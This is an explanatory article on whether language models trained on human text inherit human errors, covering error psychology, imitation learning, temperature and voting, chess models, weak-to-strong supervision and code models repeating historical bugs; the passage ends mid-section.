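# Whether models trained on human text absorb human carelessness, and how training can filter it out

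## What would it mean for a model to inherit human carelessness?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities learned from examples. People wrote most of these examples, which include web pages, books, forum threads and computer code. Developers first train the model to predict this text, and the model gains many of its useful abilities, from grammar to programming, through this training.

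Some human errors end up in the text that models are trained on. For example, a programmer copies a snippet that never checks its input, or a forum answer recommends a command that deletes more than the asker wanted. A model that learns to predict such text may learn to make the same errors. This worry became more practical once companies began to deploy language models as agents, which run commands, edit files and send messages on someone's behalf, because an agent's careless command takes effect at once. How justified the worry is depends on which human errors reach the training text and how training affects what the model learns from them.

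### How people err

Psychologists classify errors by where the action departed from the intention. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. Habit accounts for many slips. Norman describes driving home from the university with the intention of stopping at the fish store. The route to the store is almost identical to the route home, so a driver who is thinking of something else at the turn drives straight home out of habit.

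The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by whether the action went as planned and, if it did, whether the plan was good. An action that departs from the plan is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. An action that follows the plan but misses its goal is a mistake. In Reason's hospital examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has slipped, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment, not knowing that kidney disease requires one, has made a knowledge-based mistake.

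Reason argues that human errors follow patterns. The same situations keep producing the same errors in different people, and about 40% of absent-minded slips are what he calls strong habit intrusions, in which a person carries out a whole well-practised routine instead of the one they intended. When people lack attention or knowledge, they fall back on whatever response is frequent and familiar in that setting. This matters for a model that imitates people because it can learn errors that recur in a regular form, while scattered errors may cancel out.

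### Consequence-blind actions

"Careless" is a loose word that covers some of each of these. The narrower idea of a consequence-blind action is easier to test. This is an action a person takes without considering harm they could have foreseen from what they knew.

Reason recounts how, in the summer of 1982, a bus driver on a country route in Wales tried to take a double-decker under a low railway bridge. The bridge sheared off the top deck and six people died. The driver normally drove that route in a single-decker, and he told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus." If someone had asked him a minute earlier what he was driving, he would presumably have answered correctly, but he didn't use that knowledge when he approached the bridge.

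Norman describes an experimental text editor that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. A user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript, and then made the damage impossible to undo. Users of such an editor know that it has two modes, but they can fail to notice which one they are in.

Malice, ignorance, false belief and consequence-blindness can all produce the same outward act. For example, an administrator might leave a port open on a firewall, which creates a gap in the network's defences. *Micro-Behavioral Accidental Click Detection System for Preventing Slip-Based Human Error* gives the forgotten port as an example of a lapse. A malicious administrator leaves it open for an accomplice. An ignorant one never learned that intruders look for open ports, and could not have foreseen the harm. One with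 a false belief may have thought very carefully about the consequences, but a colleague wrongly said that the port was shut. A consequence-blind administrator knows that the port is open and that open ports are dangerous, but moves on to the next job without thinking about it.

*Reducing number entry errors* makes a similar point about a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. The person may have been trying to claim higher expenses, copied a number from the wrong receipt, or pressed the wrong key, and the figure alone does not show which. Training text mostly records what people did and only sometimes why, so a model can learn the careless act without acquiring anything like inattention. For a model, the nearest equivalent of "what they knew" is information in its input, or facts it gives correctly when asked. Calling a model's action consequence-blind is then a claim about its behaviour, that it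 acted even though the harm could be predicted from such information.

*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) uses "consequence-blindness" differently, to mean the tendency of safety-trained models to judge a request by its wording rather than by the outcome of answering it.

### Prediction as imitation

The first stage of a model's training is pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the token the writer used more probable. Training does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the writer's token, averaged over the training text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

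*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, the most basic method for teaching a machine by example. A demonstrator, usually a person, acts in a series of situations, and the machine learns to predict what the demonstrator did in each. A self-driving car, for example, learns to predict how the driver turned the wheel given the view of the road. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

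Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, and this decides what happens to errors. Suppose that in some situation the demonstrators take a careless action 2% of the time, and let q be the probability that the model gives to that action. The expected loss in that situation is

L(q) = −0.02 log q − 0.98 log(1 − q)

which reaches its minimum at q = 0.02. With natural logarithms the loss there is about 0.098. A far more careful model, with q = 0.001, has a loss of about 0.139, and a model that rules the careless action out altogether has an infinite loss. Training therefore penalises a model for being more careful than the people it imitates, just as it does for being less careful. A perfect imitator of people who err 2% of the time in some situation errs 2% of the time there.

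Rohatgi and colleagues describe how close a real learner comes to this ideal. If the family of models being trained includes one that matches the demonstrators, the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, shrinks towards zero between the learned distribution and the demonstrators' own as the number of training sequences grows, however long the sequences are. When finished pieces of text are scored between 0 and 1, the model's average score can fall below the demonstrators' average by no more than this distance. It also can't rise above their average by more than this distance, because the same argument applies to one minus the score. If text scores 1 when it contains no careless action and 0 when it contains one, a model with enough data ends up as careful as its demonstrators, but no more careful.

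The loss doesn't depend on how much harm an action does. A mistyped word and a command that wipes a database add the same amount to the loss if the model gave them the same probability. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls pretraining "consequence-blind" in another sense, because the human text already exists and the model's predictions can't change what comes next in it. A driver who hits a bridge learns from the crash, but a model trained on a record of the drive is scored only on how well it predicted the steering.

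The public seldom uses base models directly. Developers usually fine-tune them first, which means training them further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Preference training has people or other models compare outputs, then makes the preferred kind more probable. Reinforcement learning scores the model's attempts at tasks, for instance by running a program's tests, and makes behaviour that scored well more probable. Preference training and reinforcement learning don't aim to match the frequencies in human text, so they can push a model's error rate above or below the human one. Even a base model without further training may not err at the rate it learned, because its error rate also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable outputs.

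### Three different rates

The 2% in the worked example was a frequency in the training data, which is different from how often people err. The base rate of a human error is the number of times it happens per opportunity in a stated population, and engineers have measured it for some kinds of task. Of these errors, a language model trains only on those that remain in text.

Writers remove many of their errors before anyone else sees them. Norman found that people catch many slips as they make them, or even just before. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that someone who notices an error while writing an article deletes the line, so web pages seldom contain an error followed immediately by its correction. For example, a writer who mistypes one word in 50 and corrects all but one in 100 of those errors would publish only one typing error in every 5,000 words.

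Disasters, by contrast, are overrepresented in text. Reason observes that most errors have no consequences and that many go unnoticed by the person who makes them and by everyone nearby. Minor departures from safe practice are common but leave little explanation behind, while organisations investigate major accidents and report them at length. Administrators rarely write about checking a directory before emptying it. Suppose, with invented figures, that administrators empty the wrong directory once in 1,000 attempts, that one in ten of these accidents leads to a public account, and that one uneventful deletion in 10,000 is mentioned anywhere. A million deletions would then produce about 100 accounts of disaster and about 100 mentions of ordinary success, so about half the deletions described in text would be accidents, even though only one in 1,000 actually goes wrong. Accounts of these accidents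 usually describe the deletion as a mistake, and a model that predicts them well learns that context along with the act.

Next-token prediction pulls a base model's error rate towards the rate in its training text. The model can learn how often people make errors in life only from what they wrote down. If a model makes a certain error about as often as people do, that alone is weak evidence that it inherited the error, because the error may be much rarer or much more common in the text than in life, and the match may be a coincidence. A model that errs less than people may have trained on text that its writers had already corrected.

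### Errors with no human source

An inherited error is one that a model makes because people made it in the training data. If we removed the human errors from the data and changed nothing else, the model should stop making the inherited error, or at least make it less often. Many language model errors would remain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved as much for base models by assuming training data with no errors in it at all. They divide the plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and then construct a test. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. They turn the language model into a classifier by counting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their result is

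err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the texts above the threshold.

A model that misclassifies valid statements and errors will generate errors at roughly twice its misclassification rate. Both kinds of misclassification add to the error rate. When an error is classified as valid, the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. When valid texts fall below that threshold, the training distribution places some probability on texts below it, and a model with a small δ must place nearly as much there. Valid texts below the threshold can account for only a little of the model's probability there, at most |V|/|E| in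 total, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of two arises because the test uses an equal mix of valid texts and errors.

Both subtracted terms are often small. For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, with "I don't know" as a further valid answer, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of the texts above the threshold up or down would reduce the cross-entropy, and training would normally have found that improvement already. The bound then depends mainly on the misclassification rate, which is high for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues derive a further bound for such facts. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

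The theorem does not make errors inevitable for every model. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that recites a random document from error-free data, but both predict text poorly. A model that matched the training distribution perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. Kalai and colleagues also list human errors in the training data ("garbage in, garbage out") among the causes of model error, and they expect flawed data to push error rates above their bound. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, describes hallucination as "not purely garbage-in garbage-out".

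Other errors come from the way a model represents its task. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Few people who can spell would get this wrong. The model probably failed because it receives the word in chunks, as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. Errors can also grow with the length of the sequence. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when no model in the family can match the demonstrators exactly, next-token prediction may produce a model whose squared distance from them grows in proportion to that length, even though the family contains a much closer model. A familiar example is a self-driving car that drifts slowly off the road as its small deviations add up.

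Ye and colleagues produced errors of this uninherited kind in a controlled experiment. They trained models from scratch on school-style arithmetic problems and correct solutions, all generated by a program, so the models had no human mistakes to copy. A model solved more than 99% of problems with up to 15 operations, the range covered in training, and about 78% of problems with 23 operations. The most common reasoning error was starting on a quantity before working out the numbers it depended on, which would look like carelessness in a pupil's work.

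## When do human errors cancel out in training, and when does the model keep them?

A model that imitates people perfectly makes errors as often as they do if its outputs are sampled at the frequencies it learned. Sampling at a low temperature favours the more probable outputs, which can make the model more careful than any of the people it learned from, or make it repeat one of their common bad habits every time. The result depends largely on whether the errors are random or systematic. A random error varies from person to person or from one occasion to the next, so no single wrong answer dominates. A systematic error is one that many people make in the same way, or that follows a consistent rule.

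### Temperature and voting

The temperature, τ, changes the learned probabilities before the software picks an output. If the model gives action i the probability p_i, then sampling at temperature τ picks it with probability

p_i(τ) = p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, the formula doesn't change the probabilities. Below 1, it raises each probability to a power greater than 1, which shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, and then rescales them to add up to 1. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most probable action approaches 1.

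Suppose that in some situation people take the right action 70% of the time and make each of six different errors 5% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies exactly errs 30% of the time at temperature 1. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.49 for the right action and 0.0025 for each error, or 0.015 for all six. The model then errs about 3% of the time (0.015/0.505). At temperature 0 it never errs. The right action doesn't need a majority, as long as it is more common than any single error. If people took it 30% of the time and made each of seven different errors 10% of the time, they would usually be wrong, but the model at temperature 0 would always be right.

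Now suppose that 55% of people share one wrong habit and the other 45% act correctly. A model that learns from them errs 55% of the time at temperature 1, about 60% at 0.5, about 88% at 0.1, and always at 0.

Sampling at a low temperature can make even a systematic error rare. If 2% of people make the same careless choice and everyone else acts correctly, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the error rate to about 0.04%. Low temperature preserves an error only when it is the most common response given the information available to the model. Habits are a likely source of such errors, but most habit slips happen on only a small share of occasions.

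### Models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this voting lets a model outperform everyone who supplied its data. They call these people experts, score each action with a reward, and define transcendence as the model earning a higher average reward than the best expert. Their idealised learner has unlimited data and can fit any function, so it learns the exact average of the experts' probabilities.

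Zhang and colleagues first prove that at temperature 1 the learner's average reward equals the mean of the experts' rewards, so the learner can't outperform the best expert. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply the answer in any situation. Real text may break this assumption, for instance if people mostly answer the questions they understand, and they leave that case open.

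The paper then considers a single expert who takes the best action except that, with probability ρ, the expert picks uniformly at random from all available actions. With |Y| actions, the best one has probability (1 − ρ) + ρ/|Y| and each of the others has ρ/|Y|. The best action is therefore the most probable for any ρ below 1, and a model that learns these probabilities beats the expert at a low enough temperature. For example, an expert who picks at random 90% of the time among 20 actions is wrong 85.5% of the time. The best action still has a probability of 14.5%, compared with 4.5% for each of the others, so the model would always choose it at temperature 0. Human errors are rarely spread this evenly, because people fall back on familiar responses.

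In the theorem's case with several experts, each expert acts perfectly in a separate set of situations and guesses everywhere else. Suppose there are five experts and ten actions. In any situation, one expert puts all their probability on the best action and the other four spread theirs evenly, so the average is 28% for the best action and 8% for each of the others. At low temperature, the model therefore acts correctly in every situation, which no single expert can do. The argument fails if the uninformed experts share a misconception. If all four put their probability on the same wrong action, that action would get 80% of the average, and the model would choose it at low temperature.

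Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess because a player's rating measures skill closely. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four. They took roughly a billion games from Lichess, a free online chess site, and trained models on versions of this data that left out players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models had 50 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned to predict game transcripts character by character. They received no board, rules or ratings. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, set to three levels.

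At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap at any temperature, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves varied most in the 1000 dataset and least in the 1500 one. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with random errors added, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player with random errors added, and presumably lacks some understanding that 2000 players have.

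The diversity explanation is plausible, but three caps are not much evidence for it. The two successful models both stopped at about 1500, so the third may have reached the limit for a model this small trained only on transcripts. The diversity measure also leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique.

Low temperature helped mainly in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games played by the 1000 model and compared each move with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the way weaker players lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder differently, the vote removes the blunder. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice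 rose from 23% to 30%, so most moves still differed from it. Zhang and colleagues interpret their results as errors being averaged away, and say they are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

### Models built to make human mistakes

The Maia chess models were built for the opposite purpose, to play as people do, blunders included. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) adapted the design of AlphaZero, which became superhuman by playing against itself, but trained their models on human games. They made nine versions, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from the 1100s to the 1900s. They also removed the look-ahead search that makes chess programs strong, because searching made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting human moves.

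Each version predicted best at or near the level of its training data, where it matched just over half of the moves. Versions of Stockfish matched 33% to 41%. Every weakened version of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones, and it lost games through mistakes unlike those of weak human players. Two players can therefore have the same rating but make quite different mistakes.

Maia always plays the move it considers most probable, which is equivalent to temperature 0. By the voting argument, it should lose its players' random errors and keep the ones that most of them share. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version plays above the level of its training data, and they compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players who average out their idiosyncratic mistakes. Maia still makes many human-like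 blunders. When a person makes a terrible one, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. In those positions the blunder was the model's most probable move, so lowering the temperature would only make Maia more likely to play it.

Players of different strengths commonly make different errors. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move, which the versions for weaker players predict and the versions from about 1500 upwards do not. The separate versions sometimes predicted that players would find the right move at one level, miss it at the next and find it again at the one after. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes both players' ratings as input. Its probability for the correct move rose steadily with the rating in 27% of randomly sampled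 positions, compared with 1% for the original versions.

Later models are better at this kind of imitation. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*, also uses the players' ratings and predicts 57.1% of human moves in a set of about 884,000 positions. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which learned only from human games and adds a small amount of search when it plays. Over 7,483 games against people of all levels, its strength differed from its opponents' by 49 rating points on average.

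The contrast with the models of Zhang and colleagues comes mostly from how much information the model has about the player. A model given no rating pools the moves of everyone in its data, while a model given a rating of 1100 favors the moves most common among 1100-rated players, including any mistakes that most of them make. Language models rarely receive a rating, but a text's style or its earlier errors could serve as one.

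### When the wrong answer follows a rule

Voting acts on probabilities the model has already learned. Training could also weaken errors earlier, if wrong answers are harder to learn than right ones. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, which first appeared in March 2026 and has changed a good deal since. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

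In one version of the data, the errors were random. A wrong solution for simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x might have a mistake in the last step and give 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, all the errors for a given type of problem came from one false rule. For example, every wrong solution that expanded a bracket might multiply only the first term, turning 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5. Both versions had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

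Krestnikov measured how the model divided its probability between them:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + Σ_i P(wrong_i))

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written for that problem, about 12 on average for random errors. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%, however many forms the error could take. Models of 86 million parameters gave the right solution a share of 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed one consistent false rule. The second figure is below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and short strings tend to get more probability. Among problems whose solutions had equal lengths, the share was 49.3%.

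Training therefore favoured the right answer over random errors by about nine points, but not over a false rule applied consistently. On this dataset, the advantage appeared only at the largest of four model sizes. The smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they assigned probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in the data. On a second dataset, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59.4%, and the effect appeared from 12 million parameters upwards.

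Researchers have more often used a pairwise test, which checks whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. Suppose the error can take N forms and the model has learned only the frequencies. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N. With 12 forms, each wrong answer gets about 4%, so the right answer wins every comparison even though right and wrong answers are equally probable overall. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models, the right solution won 87.4% of the pairwise comparisons, which is 37 points above chance and about four times the advantage the full sum shows.

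The pairwise result is a misleading measure of what training favours, but splitting probability among different wrong answers does affect what the model outputs at low temperature. When half of the probability is split this way, the right answer is usually the most probable single answer. Krestnikov had the models solve 500 new problems, always choosing the most probable next token. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8%, and models trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. The gap was at least ten percentage points at every size, including sizes where the full sum showed no preference for the right answer.

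The pairwise test had misled Krestnikov too. The first version of the paper claimed that models favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description, so a more complicated set of false rules would lose more probability. The main evidence came from data in which each problem's error followed one of several false rules, picked at random. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%. But when Krestnikov later summed over all the possible wrong answers, the right answer's share of the probability hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%, and with ten rules it fell to 38.7%. A second experiment, which varied how many constants a false rule had to store, failed in a similar way. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, along with two others from the first version, that consistent errors push the right answer below chance and that the preference for right answers appears at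 every model size.

The share did depend on whether the model could predict which wrong answer it would see. In a further experiment, Krestnikov trained larger models and varied how the wrong answer to each problem was chosen. The figures below are for models with 474 million parameters, on problems whose solutions had equal lengths.

| How the training data selected the wrong answer | Share held by the right answer |
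|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a formula using every number in the problem, which the models never learned | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number, which the models could learn | 43.4% |
| By one false rule for every problem | 49.9% |

The contrast between random selection, a single false rule and the one-digit selector held in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The 43.4% doesn't prove that the models favoured the false system. A model that is only less sure of its arithmetic would also score below 50%, and the right answer still had 65% of the probability when compared with the one wrong answer in the data. One exception to the pattern for consistent rules was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. It did less well against the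 right answer, which scored 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter models, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

The effect of making errors more common also depended on whether they were random or consistent. With four random wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that matched frequencies would give the right answer 20% of the time, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36% of the time. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the models favored whichever rule was more common. They rated the false answer more probable in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The pairwise test is fair here because there is only one wrong answer.

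These are small models trained on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. A limited check on ordinary text agreed with the main result. Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", and the models showed no preference for the true version. Popular misconceptions, such as those in the TruthfulQA test, are closer to a consistent false rule than to random noise, so training would probably filter them poorly.

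### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a capable model on the answers of a less capable one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study how people might supervise future models that surpass them, with a small model standing in for the people. The small model, or supervisor, labelled examples, often wrongly, and a larger pretrained model, the student, learned to predict those labels. The main measure was how much of the gap the student closed between the supervisor's score and the score the student would reach if trained on correct labels. If those scores are 60% and 90%, a student that reaches 75% on the supervisor's labels has closed half of the gap, and one that copies every error has closed none of it.

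With models from the GPT-4 family, students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied by task. On standard language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even from very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it from the weakest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, the task that preference training is based on.

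The students did copy some errors. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 85% of the time, the student must share at least half of the supervisor's errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's errors, sometimes during the first pass through the data. Yet larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

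They also varied the kind of error while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels it learned from. When the supervisor used a subset of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. In the most extreme test, they added the weak model's answer to every question, which made copying trivial. The average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and the confidence term didn't restore much of it.

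Burns and colleagues note that their students were poor at imitating small models, but a future model may be very good at imitating people. This seriously limits the analogy, because pretraining on human text gives a model extensive training in predicting human errors, and Maia shows how predictable some of them are.

Later theory tries to say which errors a student will copy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the core of an earlier result by Charikar and colleagues as

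student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is the disagreement between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels after training, and ε is a correction term. A student that reproduces every label has no misfit, so the inequality guarantees no improvement. Results like this often assume that the student can represent the truth.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the picture more exact for a simple linear student. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, e_in, and a part that it can't, e_out. The average squared errors are then

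supervisor: ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student: ‖e_in‖² + A

where A is the error the student would make even if all the labels were correct. The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second, so it beats its supervisor when ‖e_out‖² is larger than A. In one of their examples the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds. The student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' large errors lie outside what the student can represent. A supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't settle how much a student will learn from it.

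This account alone can't explain why larger students copied fewer errors in Burns and colleagues' experiments, since a larger student can presumably represent more errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other advantages that theorists have given the student, such as stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) or stopping training before the student has absorbed the errors, and asks whether the student needs any such advantage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that developers should avoid training the student for too long. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasises whether the strong model already knows the correct answer, in which case the weak labels mainly have to elicit that answer.

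Imitating a weaker model can also damage a student that is already good at the task. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that direct imitation limits the student to less capable behaviour and erodes its general abilities. It instead proposes comparing two weaker models, one better at the task than the other, and training the student towards the difference between them.

Using several supervisors is like taking a vote, and it has the same weakness. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data can't in general show which supervisors a student should trust, because disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but not which errors they all share. Finding a shared error takes some labels that are known to be correct. The number needed depends on how much the unlabelled data leaves unresolved, and can be small.

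## Do code models repeat programmers' slips?

Computer code is a good place to look for inherited errors because programmers keep records of their corrections. Version-control software stores each change to a project, called a commit, so researchers can recover a faulty line, the line that replaced it, and the code above it. They can then give a model the code above and see whether it writes the faulty line or the corrected one.

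### Bugs with a one-line fix

In 2020, Rafael-Michael Karampatsis and Charles Sutton published ManySStuBs4J, a large collection of such pairs whose name is short for "many simple, stupid bugs for Java". Each bug sits in a single statement and fits one of 16 templates, such as using the wrong variable name, calling the wrong method or swapping two arguments. These bugs are easy to fix but hard to find. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reports that one occurs about every 1,600 lines, that automatic code checkers miss them, and that programmers take around 240 days to fix them.

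Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, give an example of this kind from another collection. A program had two path objects, p1 and p2, and needed an iterator (an object that steps through a path's parts) for each. For the second path, the programmer wrote

`iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null)`

and the fix changed one character:

`iterator2 = p2.getPathIterator(null)`

This looks like a slip in Reason's sense, since nobody would plan to read p1 twice. GPT-3.5 also wrote p1 when given the code above this line.

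Jesse and colleagues ran this test on 16,899 bugs, which they selected from the 63,923 in ManySStuBs4J by dropping duplicates and any bug whose fix came with other changes. Each model continued the code from just before the bug, and software checked whether the continuation matched the known bug or the known fix. The largest version of Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early GitHub Copilot coding assistant, wrote the known bug in 4,452 cases (26%), the known fix in 2,267 (13%) and neither in 10,180 (60%). It wrote the bug about twice as often as the fix. Among the other models, the ratio of bugs to fixes ranged from 2.1 for the smallest PolyCoder model to 1.3 for the largest CodeGen model.

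Most of the wrong completions did not repeat the programmer's bug. Jesse and colleagues read 401 of the Codex completions that matched neither the bug nor its fix, and judged 90% of them wrong. If that rate holds for the rest, roughly half of all completions were wrong in some other way, about twice as many as repeated the bug. But the code above a line often doesn't show what the programmer meant to do next, so some of these completions may have been sensible guesses at a different program.

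Codex wrote many more fixes when the prompt included information about the programmer's intention. When Jesse and colleagues inserted an automatically written comment describing the correct line, Codex wrote 5,149 fixes and 5,329 bugs. Such a comment partly reveals the answer. But comments written from the buggy line also raised the number of fixes, to 3,880, so some of the improvement must have come from information about the line's general purpose.

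Codex also tended to repeat the bugs people had been slow to correct. The bugs it reproduced had lasted a median of 265 commits, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fix. Perhaps these bugs look like ordinary code, so people miss them and models reproduce them. They had also been in public code for longer, so they had more chances to end up in the training data.

### Exact copies and near misses

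Guo and colleagues repeated the test with seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 and several open ones, on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java bugs. They scored the first line of each completion by how closely its text resembled the buggy line and the fixed line. On average, each model produced 151 completions that matched or came closer to the fix and 149 that matched or came closer to the bug. The rest resembled neither. Guo and colleagues report that 44% of the buggy completions were identical to the historical bug, although their counts for each model add up to 415 of 1,043, or 40%. The share ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o.

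The totals are nearly equal partly because of the scoring. A bug and its fix often differ by only a few characters, so a line that matches neither can be closer to one of them for reasons unrelated to the error. If we count only exact matches, the seven models wrote the fix 495 times and the bug 415 times, a much better result than Codex's.

GPT-4o's high share probably comes from memorised text. On Defects4J it reproduced 152 bugs and 151 fixes exactly. Guo and colleagues also tested it on ConDefects, a set of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023 that are less likely to be in its training data. On that set, only 117 of its 567 buggy completions (21%) were exact copies of the original bugs, and it wrote the exact fix 212 times.

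Neither a low temperature nor a vote removed most of the bugs in these completions, as they should have if the bugs were random errors. Among GPT-4o's completions that resembled either the correct or the buggy version, 49% resembled the correct one at a temperature of 0.1 and 51% at 1.6. Voting, by choosing whichever of several completions was most like the others, gave 51% on average. Where a programmer is known to have slipped, the wrong line may often be as probable as the right one. The coarse scoring may also have hidden some improvement.

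### Whether the model had seen the bug

None of this shows that a model repeats a bug because the bug was in its training data. Programmers had fixed every bug in Jesse and colleagues' test by February 2019, before anyone collected the Codex training data, but that data could still include the buggy versions because old copies of code stay online after programmers update the original. Mahmoud Jahanshahi and Audris Mockus found that about 17% of the files in the Stack v2, a 68-terabyte public collection of code for training models, are copies for which a newer version exists, and that around 17% of those newer versions fix a bug. On these figures, about 3% of the files contain a bug that someone has already corrected elsewhere.

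In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of StarCoder2, along with Mellum-4B and SmolLM3, on the same 16,899 pairs. All of these models learned code mainly from the Stack v2. The researchers checked whether the buggy line, the fixed line or both from each pair occurred in that collection, to separate bugs that were in the training data from those that were not.

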